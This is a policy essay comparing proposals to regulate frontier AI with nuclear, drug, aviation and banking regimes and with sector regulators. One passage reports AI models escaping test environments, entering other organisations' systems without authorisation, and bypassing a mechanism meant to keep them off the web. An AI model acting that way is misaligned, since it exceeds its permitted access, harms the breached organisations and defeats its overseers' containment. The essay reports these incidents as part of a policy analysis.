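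His second reply is only partly convincing. The computer scientist Togelius (2023), in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms*, points out that a bomb needs uranium, special centrifuges and thousands of people, whereas AI methods can run on any computer. He concludes that effective control would mean watching what people do on their laptops. This is far from true for today's frontier, since one H100 chip would need nearly 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. But his warning would be more realistic if dangerous abilities needed only a few chips. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for licensing frontier AI, cites a projection that abilities which cost $150 million to train in 2024 will cost $1 million by 2028 and under $100,000 before 2030.

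The IAEA's record is mixed. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today nine do. Alliances are part of the reason, because countries under American protection had less need for a bomb. The agency spends only about €160 million a year from its regular budget on verification, well under 1% of the cost of a 1 GW data centre. But before 1991 inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites and missed a secret weapons programme, part of it at a location they were inspecting. Governments then gave the agency wider powers in countries that accepted them. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

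### Drug trials and the cost of caution

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls a new medicine from its first use in people. Before the first trial, the manufacturer submits laboratory and animal results and waits 30 days, during which the FDA can block the trial. Phase 1 trials test doses on about 20 to 100 people, phase 2 trials involve up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 trials usually involve 300 to 3,000. In most of the larger trials, researchers assign the drug at random so that they can attribute a difference in outcomes to the drug. About one in ten drugs that enter trials reaches the market.

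The company must prove that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. FDA experts re-examine the data and usually have 6 to 10 months to decide. The whole process typically takes seven to eight years, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Hinton says satisfying the FDA costs about $1 billion, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). Published estimates vary from several hundred million dollars to more than $2 billion, largely because researchers count failed drugs differently.

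Drug trials can't find every danger. If none of n patients suffers a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/n. A trial of 3,000 people can therefore miss a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. For this reason the FDA collects reports of harm after approval, and it can change a drug's label or take the drug off the market.

Thalidomide is the most famous evidence that prior approval saves lives. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) recounts that the sedative caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies. *Certified Safe* counts only 17 affected births in the United States, where the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had refused to approve the drug. The law at the time gave the agency 60 days to object, and she kept the application open by repeatedly asking for better evidence. A less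 persistent reviewer might have let the drug through. In 1962 Congress extended the deadline and required proof that drugs work.

A regulator's mistake is easier to see when it approves a harmful drug than when it delays a good one, because patients harmed by the delay may never hear of the drug. In the 1980s AIDS activists protested that people were dying while the FDA reviewed treatments. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and in return the agency has agreed to target dates for its reviews. The median review time fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, according to *Certified Safe*.

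Faster reviews may have made drugs somewhat less safe. A 2008 study led by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. One well-known failure, the painkiller Vioxx, had a different cause. The FDA approved Vioxx in 1999, and it increased the risk of heart attacks. Its maker withdrew it in September 2004, and an FDA scientist later estimated that it had probably caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

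In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a compulsory government evaluation of frontier models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the evaluators could not block a model, and that a developer could release it if the evaluators missed their deadline. This would be weaker than the FDA's 1938 rule, under which officials could refuse a drug within 60 days.

### The argument over an FDA for AI

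In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine whether this kind of approval would suit frontier AI. They see a benefit, because a company has a reason to test more when the regulator's standard is higher than its own. But they warn that copying the FDA would work badly, for four reasons.

It is unclear what a regulator would be approving, because developers keep changing a model and customers connect it to new tools, whereas a pill is the same in every pharmacy. The possible harms are so uncertain that nobody can give them sensible probabilities. Harm can also spread far beyond the user, while most drugs mainly endanger the patient who takes them. Many companies share responsibility for an AI product, including those that supply data, train the model and build applications. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments first learn from lighter rules and better tests, and they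 leave open requiring approval later.

*Certified Safe*, published the same month, is more optimistic. Much like Belfield, it proposes a new agency that would approve training and release separately, but it would borrow the agency's method from aircraft certification. While the model was training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would design an experiment for each one. The list could specify how and where people may use the model, which would solve part of the problem of defining the product. But *Certified Safe* counts writing a complete list and finding reliable experiments among the plan's major challenges.

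It also admits that delay may be hard to avoid. A developer that trains two frontier models a year would have nearly finished two successors by the end of an 11-month review. Many AI tests take hours or days, so AI reviews should be much shorter than drug reviews. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that well-designed checks can shorten total development time even for medicines. This argument is plausible when an early check stops a company from wasting years on a bad product, but weaker when a finished model is only waiting for approval.

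AI has no equivalent of a drug trial with an agreed measure of success. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that regulators must publicly choose an acceptable failure rate before engineers can test whether a system meets it. No major government has done so. Suppose a government decided that a model could give dangerous help in at most one conversation in a million. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need three million tests without a failure to show that the model met this limit. The tests would cost only about $1,200 at 0.04 cents an answer, the price Roodman and Bye found for a hard science question. It would be harder to judge the answers and to make the tests resemble real use, including attempts by clever people to trick the model. Even a very low failure rate might be too high if a failure could mean losing control of the AI.

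Khan finds that experts have no agreed way to measure two of the four main risks in OpenAI's plan, loss of control and the ability of AI to improve itself. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have US agencies publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. That seems too little time to develop a scale that is supposed to cover loss of control.

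Legal objections seem easier to answer. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval rules would be constitutional and that an agency could keep them more flexible than older regimes. Khan is more cautious about flexibility, because a US agency that changes binding rules normally has to publish a draft, consider comments and give reasons.

Other critics object to licensing itself. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, expects licences to concentrate power, and Togelius would regulate products such as credit scoring or cancer diagnosis instead of the models behind them. Product rules would work better for those uses, since a cancer test has a measurable error rate, but they would not work better for loss of control during development. Howard's concern is serious for small companies, and Khan, who does not oppose regulation, warns that compulsory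 tests could act as a "tollbooth" for new entrants to the frontier.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill published on 4 December 2026, would require independent tests before anyone used or released covered systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

### Airliners and delegated checks

In the United States, a manufacturer needs the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify an aircraft's design, the factory that builds it and each finished plane. The company and the FAA first agree which rules apply, then the company uses calculations, ground tests and test flights to show that the design meets each one. Certifying a new type takes five to nine years. Even certifying the Boeing 737 MAX, an update of an old design, took five years and about 110,000 hours of FAA staff time.

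The usual standard for a failure that would destroy an airliner is less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could prove that an aircraft meets this standard by flying it, because the 3/n rule would require three billion hours without an accident. Engineers instead combine the known failure rates of parts. If three independent systems each fail in one hour out of a thousand, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. A frontier model has no separate parts with known failure rates. A developer could surround it with several safeguards, but one clever attack might defeat them all, so multiplying their failure rates could understate the risk.

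Flying has become very safe. Researchers at MIT found that the worldwide risk of death fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, navigation and training contributed to this, along with certification. *Certified Safe* counted only two deaths in American commercial aviation after 2010, but that count predates the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington, which killed 67 people.

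The 737 MAX exposed a weakness in how the FAA checks designs. The agency has too few specialists to examine everything, so it lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing later made the software more powerful, and key FAA officials did not know. Boeing also persuaded the agency to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, yet the agency grounded the planes only after the second, and later than most other countries.

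AI regulators would face the same shortage of expertise, and theirs would probably be worse. Amodei wants an FAA-style system in which qualified outsiders test large models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. The outsiders could be officials or government-authorised private testers. Khan thinks that, with only about five frontier developers, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. The MAX case supports her point about independence, and also suggests that developers should have to tell testers about every important change made to a model after they examine it.

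Amodei runs a company that such rules would cover, so he has an interest in their design. But his proposal goes further than OpenAI's because it would allow the government to say no. He also says the most powerful systems may eventually need controls closer to those on nuclear materials.

Aviation also has systems for learning from mistakes. US airlines must report accidents and certain serious incidents immediately. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the FAA, investigates crashes and can criticise the regulator. Pilots who confidentially report their own errors to a system run by NASA get some protection from punishment. California and New York have copied the first of these measures by requiring frontier developers to report serious AI incidents. Reportable incidents will be harder to define than in aviation, where a crash is obvious. Khan points out that four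 years after Congress ordered companies to report serious cyberattacks on infrastructure, officials still hadn't settled which attacks were reportable.

A regulator can also ground an unsafe plane under known rules, with evidence that other countries can examine. AI recalls don't yet work this way. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The government had shown that it could stop a model but had not said in advance what would justify doing so, which left companies guessing and allied governments worried that they could lose access at any time.

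### Banks and the effect of size thresholds

A bank needs a charter before it opens, and its founders must show that they have enough money, competent managers and a credible plan. For national banks, officials aim to decide within about four months of receiving an application. Unlike the makers of drugs or aircraft, banks then remain under close supervision for as long as they operate. Examiners regularly inspect their books, with permanent teams assigned to the largest banks.

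The most important continuing rule concerns capital, the money that owners stand to lose before depositors do:

capital ratio = capital ÷ assets weighted by risk

Most large banks need capital equal to at least 7% of their risk-weighted assets. A bank with $100 billion in mortgages, weighted at 50%, and $50 billion in government bonds, weighted at zero, would have $50 billion in weighted assets and need $3.5 billion in capital. The rule restrains risk but doesn't limit the bank's size, because the bank can always grow if its owners put in more money.

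Silicon Valley Bank easily met this test at the end of 2022, with a ratio of about 12%. But its bonds had lost value as interest rates rose, and the losses it did not yet have to recognise were nearly as large as its capital. In March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day, and the bank failed. Its supervisors had seen much of the problem but had not forced the bank to fix it. They had 31 unresolved findings against it, including some about the risks that brought it down. A FLOP count could mislead AI regulators in the same way as the bank's capital ratio, by precisely measuring something other than the risk that matters.

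Deposit insurance and supervision have still done much good. About 9,000 American banks failed from 1930 to 1933. In 1934, the first year of federal deposit insurance, only nine insured banks failed, although economic recovery also helped. No depositor has lost insured money since. The burden of complying with regulation falls most heavily on small banks. A 2016 analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that compliance took 8.7% of operating costs, excluding interest, at the smallest banks and 2.9% at those with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets.

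In banking, a size threshold can affect how companies near it grow. After the 2008 crisis, US banks with more than $50 billion in assets had to follow stricter rules. New York Community Bank stayed just below that line for years. In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion and let officials apply some rules to banks with at least $100 billion. The bank then grew by buying other banks and passed $100 billion in 2023. Less than a year later it cut its dividend, partly to meet the tougher standards for its new size, and its share price fell 38% in a day.

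Silicon Valley Bank had lobbied for a higher threshold. After Congress raised it, the bank's assets roughly tripled in two years under lighter rules than the old law would have imposed. The old rules might not have saved the bank, but they would have required more tests while it was growing fastest. The banks' behaviour supports the worry that AI developers might limit their growth near the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws. If the rules tightened in several smaller steps, a company would have less reason to stop just below one of them.

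Two proposals for AI borrow from finance. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would put independent examiners inside AI companies, as supervisors do at large banks and nuclear plants. Silicon Valley Bank's failure suggests that examiners also need the power and the will to make a company act on what they find. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported that the industry and the Trump administration might soon agree to model the proposed industry body for AI on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers and is funded by its members. The AI industry would then be helping to check itself, which was also a problem with the Boeing 737 MAX.

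### Has anyone capped these industries?

None of the four industries is controlled mainly by general limits on investment or electricity use, though there are some caps on output, materials or single companies.

France limited its nuclear capacity to 63.2 GW in 2015 to make room for other energy sources, and removed the limit in 2023. The United States sets yearly production quotas for opioids. After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 of the planes a month until its quality improved. From 2018 to 2025, the Federal Reserve barred the bank Wells Fargo from growing because its staff had opened millions of accounts customers never asked for.

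The closest parallel to a compute cap is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which shows that a physical cap can be easy to verify and still depend entirely on political support. The agreement limited Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges at its main enrichment plant and 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, and inspectors confirmed that Iran was keeping to those main limits. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year.

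Most of these caps apply to a dangerous material or to a company that has lost its regulator's trust. In other cases, governments let an industry grow as long as each company can show that its product or conduct is safe enough. The main argument for capping compute instead is that nobody can test for the danger, which would make this approach much less useful.

| Regime | What officials measure | Who must prove what | How well experts understand the risk | How easy it is to enforce |
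|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor licence | Plant design and accident risk | Operator must show safety before building | Well | Easy: few large, fixed sites |
| Nuclear material controls | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Operator must account for its stock | Well | Easy at declared sites, hard at secret ones |
| Drug approval | Effects on patients in trials | Company must show that benefits outweigh risks | Fairly well; rare effects appear later | Easy for legal sales |
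| Aircraft certification | Compliance with each design rule | Manufacturer must show compliance | Very well for familiar designs | Fairly easy, if the regulator has enough experts |
| Bank rules | Capital, assets and cash | Founders must earn a charter; bank must keep meeting the ratios | Fairly well; panics are hard to predict | Moderate: data are plentiful, but supervisors may act late |
| Compute licence or cap | FLOP or chips | Developer must show safety under a licence; no proof needed under a cap | Poorly | Easy at large sites, hard for small clusters |
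| Investment limit | Dollars | Company must show only that it stayed below the limit | Poorly for AI; better for market power | Moderate: leases and partners can hide who controls a project |
| Electricity limit | Megawatts | Owner must show only that it stayed below the limit | Well for bills and pollution, poorly for AI | Easy on the grid, harder with on-site power |
| Limits on military use | Human role in an attack | Armed forces usually satisfy their own reviewers | Partly | Hard: software is easy to change and hide |
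| Limits on surveillance | Purpose, consent and permission | Police must justify a search where a warrant rule applies | Fairly well | Moderate: agencies can buy data or use exemptions |

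## Could existing sector regulators do the job instead?

A rival approach would regulate only the use of AI, leaving developers free to build any model. Existing regulators of medicine, finance, transport, employment and utilities would apply the laws they have, as some have done for years. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States after the road-safety regulator investigated its Autopilot software. Earlier that year a tutoring company paid $365,000 to settle a claim by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that the company's hiring software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over.

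Supporters often compare AI to the internet. The Center for Data Innovation (2023) points out that the United States never set up a federal internet agency or made every internet company get a licence. Existing regulators adapted to the new risks instead.

### Software that reads scans

If a company wants to sell software that marks possible strokes on brain scans, the FDA regulates the software as a medical device because the company intends it for diagnosis. The company usually has to show that the software is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market, which seldom requires trials like those drugs need. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices listed in July 2025, or 96%, had taken this route.

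Software that detects strokes on scans poses a familiar kind of harm and is simple to test. If it finds 380 strokes in 400 scans that each contain one, its detection rate is 95%, give or take about two percentage points. After approval, the FDA can inspect the manufacturer, require reports of deaths and serious injuries, and order a recall. Since 2022, companies have also been able to get planned updates approved in advance, so they don't have to apply again for each one.

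The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had grown to 1,614 by 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, and about three-quarters of those authorised by the end of 2025 were for radiology. The true number is probably higher, because the FDA identifies devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms.

None of the AI-based medical devices on the FDA's list used generative AI or a large language model as of September, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August and received more than 500 comments, RAPS's *GenAI* reports. The paper proposes rating a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the idea in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative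 AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but warns that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients. Some lawyers quoted in Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* doubt that the agency has authority over a device that can do a doctor's job.

The FDA sees little of what happens to a model before a device maker obtains it. It can ask the maker for test results, but the maker may not know what data the model's developer used or when the developer will next change the model. In 2025 the agency was still looking for ways to identify which listed devices contained general-purpose models. Its authority also depends on a product's intended use, so it generally cannot regulate a chatbot that answers millions of medical questions if the developer does not market the chatbot for diagnosis or treatment.

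### A lending model in a bank

Bank supervisors worried about faulty models long before they worried about AI. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks how to manage this risk. They said a bank should keep a list of its models and have people who did not build a model check its data and assumptions before anyone relies on it. The bank should then keep comparing the model's predictions with what happens.

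For example, a bank's model might predict that 1,000 of 50,000 borrowers will default. If defaults were independent, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 60. So if 1,400 people default, the bank has to find out whether the model is wrong or the economy has changed. Examiners can review its tests of the model and press the bank to fix the model or stop using it. The bank must also give rejected applicants the main reasons for its decision, however complicated the model.

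In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with a more flexible version, aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators considered too new and fast-changing, though banks still have a general duty to operate safely. American regulators in medicine and banking have long experience with specialised prediction software, but much less with the general-purpose models that worry supporters of compute limits.

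Banks also buy much of their AI from other companies. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, outside suppliers provided a third of the AI uses that financial firms reported, and 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. A 1962 law lets American examiners inspect certain services that outside companies perform for banks, but it was not written for an AI developer's training runs or unreleased models.

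### Britain's regulators

Britain made the sector approach national policy in March 2023. The government gave existing regulators five principles to apply instead of proposing an AI law. The principles, which were not legally binding, were safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. Regulators published their plans the following spring, and the medicines regulator set up a scheme for companies to test AI devices under its supervision.

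The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It did not appear to have introduced a bill by early December 2026. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, some of them before release, but developers take part voluntarily.

Financial regulators have one legal way to regulate companies further up the supply chain. Since January 2025 the Treasury has been able to designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, and regulators can then investigate that supplier and set standards for its services. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers. It also said that the Treasury's and regulators' "wait and see" approach to AI could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm.

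### The White House framework

The Trump administration wants a similar arrangement. In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards, and not to create a federal body to make rules for AI. States could still enforce general laws against fraud and decide where data centres go, but they could not regulate AI development or penalise a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law.

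This would probably remove the duties that California, New York and Illinois place on developers, and some of the liability that might otherwise make them careful. But only Congress can enact it, as Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) notes. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Heads for Uphill Battle in Uncertain Congress* (2026) expressed doubt early on that it would pass, and Congress had not acted by early December.

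The administration hasn't left developers entirely alone. The framework calls for national security agencies to understand frontier models. A June executive order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts proposed 90 days. Officials have kept their framework for evaluating models private, and Nolan (2026) reports that critics fear the secrecy gives some companies a head start.

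### The accord with six developers

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor also assesses it, and an independent board committee receives their reports.

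The accord covers training, so it goes further towards overseeing developers than anything in the March framework. It is still weak. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that the six companies already had several of the practices in place.

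In December the companies agreed that each should have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The auditors may also have to judge a company largely by standards that it or its competitors wrote.

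Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells such audits, so she would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but Illinois has shown that legislators can write such rules. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation but accepts that it leaves other questions about frontier AI open.

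Government testers might provide a check on the private ones. But in November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence.

### Where the sector approach is strong, and where it stops

The best argument for existing regulators is that they understand the settings where AI can do harm. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that no single set of rules could suit every use of a general-purpose technology, and that agencies already employ people who know their industries well. Someone who has spent 20 years examining loans will probably spot a bad lending model sooner than an AI specialist. Relying on existing regulators also saves governments the cost and delay of setting up a new agency.

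The Federalist Society adds that an agency with power over all uses of AI would regulate the whole economy and take over much of Congress's work. This is a good objection to such an agency, but a weak one to an office that examines a handful of frontier models. The Society also warns that regulators dedicated to one industry are especially likely to end up serving that industry. If so, existing regulators such as the FDA and the bank supervisors face the same danger.

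Regulators may not know which of their powers apply to AI. The first Trump administration ordered agencies to review their authority in 2019, but Stanford researchers found in 2022 that 88% of the agencies they examined had not published the required plan. Nobody had produced a comprehensive survey of those powers by 2024, according to the Center for American Progress' *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

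General-purpose models also weaken the argument about cost. Suppose five developers each release two frontier models a year, and ten regulators need to know whether those models are secure and reliable. If every regulator examined every model, that would take 100 examinations a year. A shared office could examine each model once, for a total of ten, and pass on the results. In practice the regulators would probably examine none of them, since each is responsible for products in its own sector. *Are Existing American Regulators and Laws Enough to Govern AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts this with medicine, where the FDA is clearly responsible for a new drug or device before anyone can sell it.

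A more serious gap is that AI can cause harm before it becomes a product. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. According to Deutscher, the OpenAI model behind a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. These incidents did far less damage than the loss of control that some researchers fear would do. But they happened during tests inside AI companies, where regulators of medicine, banking and transport had no role.

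Defenders of the sector approach can answer that general law still applies. Duball describes a class action over the Hugging Face breach, in which the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI violated a California computer-crime law and cannot excuse itself by saying that the model acted autonomously. If courts agree, developers will have a stronger reason to contain their models, but a lawsuit comes only after the damage is done.

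### One model, four instruments

Suppose a developer uses slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model that can find serious, previously unknown flaws in the software that hospitals, banks and power companies rely on. The model could help engineers repair those flaws or help criminals use them to break in.

Sector regulators could make the targets of cyberattacks harder to attack. Since 2023, makers of internet-connected medical devices have had to show the FDA how they will find and fix security flaws. American banks must tell their regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours. Operators of important parts of the US grid have 35 days to check newly released security patches, then another 35 to install them or plan another remedy. These rules help no matter which AI model an attacker uses, but 70 days is a long time to leave a flaw unpatched if an AI can write an attack in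 hours. No sector regulator could delay the model, and none is responsible for the web browsers and operating systems that every sector uses.

Under a licence like Belfield's, officials would have checked the developer's security before training and tested the model's hacking skills partway through. They could then have delayed its release while software companies repaired the worst flaws, making the voluntary 30 days of early access mandatory. The advantage would be temporary. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a rival could match the model a year later with about 10²⁵ FLOP and would need no licence.

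A power limit would do the least. B200 chips at a 20 MW site would finish the training run in roughly two to four months, without anyone having to ask what the model could do. Using the model would then take very little electricity. Each of GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000. Even if all of that money paid for H100s rented at $2 an hour, the chips would use about 750 kilowatt-hours, less than an average American home uses in a month.

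A use ban would have to separate attack from defence. Breaking into someone's computer is already a crime, so a ban on doing it with AI would add little except heavier penalties, and foreign spies would ignore it. A ban on using AI to look for security flaws for any purpose would mostly stop people who obey the law, including those trying to fix the flaws. Neither ban addresses a model that breaks into another company's systems during a test without being told to.

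| Instrument | Before training | Before release | Once rivals have similar models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulators | No role | No power over the model | Make hospitals, banks and utilities fix flaws and report attacks |
| Compute licence | Checks security and test plans | Can delay release while others repair flaws | Little effect on models below the threshold |
| 20 MW power limit | Slows the run | None | None |
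| Ban on hostile use | None | None | Lets prosecutors punish attackers they can find |

The licence and the sector rules depend on each other here. A delay is wasted unless hospitals and utilities use it to install patches, and they can't patch flaws nobody has told them about.

### Combining the two

The EU's AI Act already splits supervision between the European Commission, which oversees the developers of general-purpose models, and national authorities, which oversee most high-risk uses. Developers must document what their models can do and where they fail, and give that documentation to companies that build on them. A medical device maker can use it in its own application for approval, which partly solves the FDA's problem of not seeing the model a device is built on.

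Mixed designs need a rule for who is responsible when a customer changes a model. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company as the developer of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than a hospital supplier would normally use. Most of the developer duties therefore stay with the original company.

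Another EU law covers the software that no sector regulator oversees. Since September 2026, companies that sell digital products in the EU have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. The duty covers browsers as well as heart monitors, and it applies whether a person or an AI found the flaw.

The United States has pieces of a similar system. Sector agencies regulate uses, three states have passed laws that impose duties on developers, and the June order encourages developers to let infrastructure operators see a model early. But it lacks a federal body that must examine frontier models, can stop a release under published rules, and must warn sector regulators about what it finds. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that how California carries out its law will influence AI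 governance in the rest of the country and abroad. If Congress adopted the March framework without adding developer duties of its own, California would lose that role, and the federal government would have only the voluntary accord to replace it.
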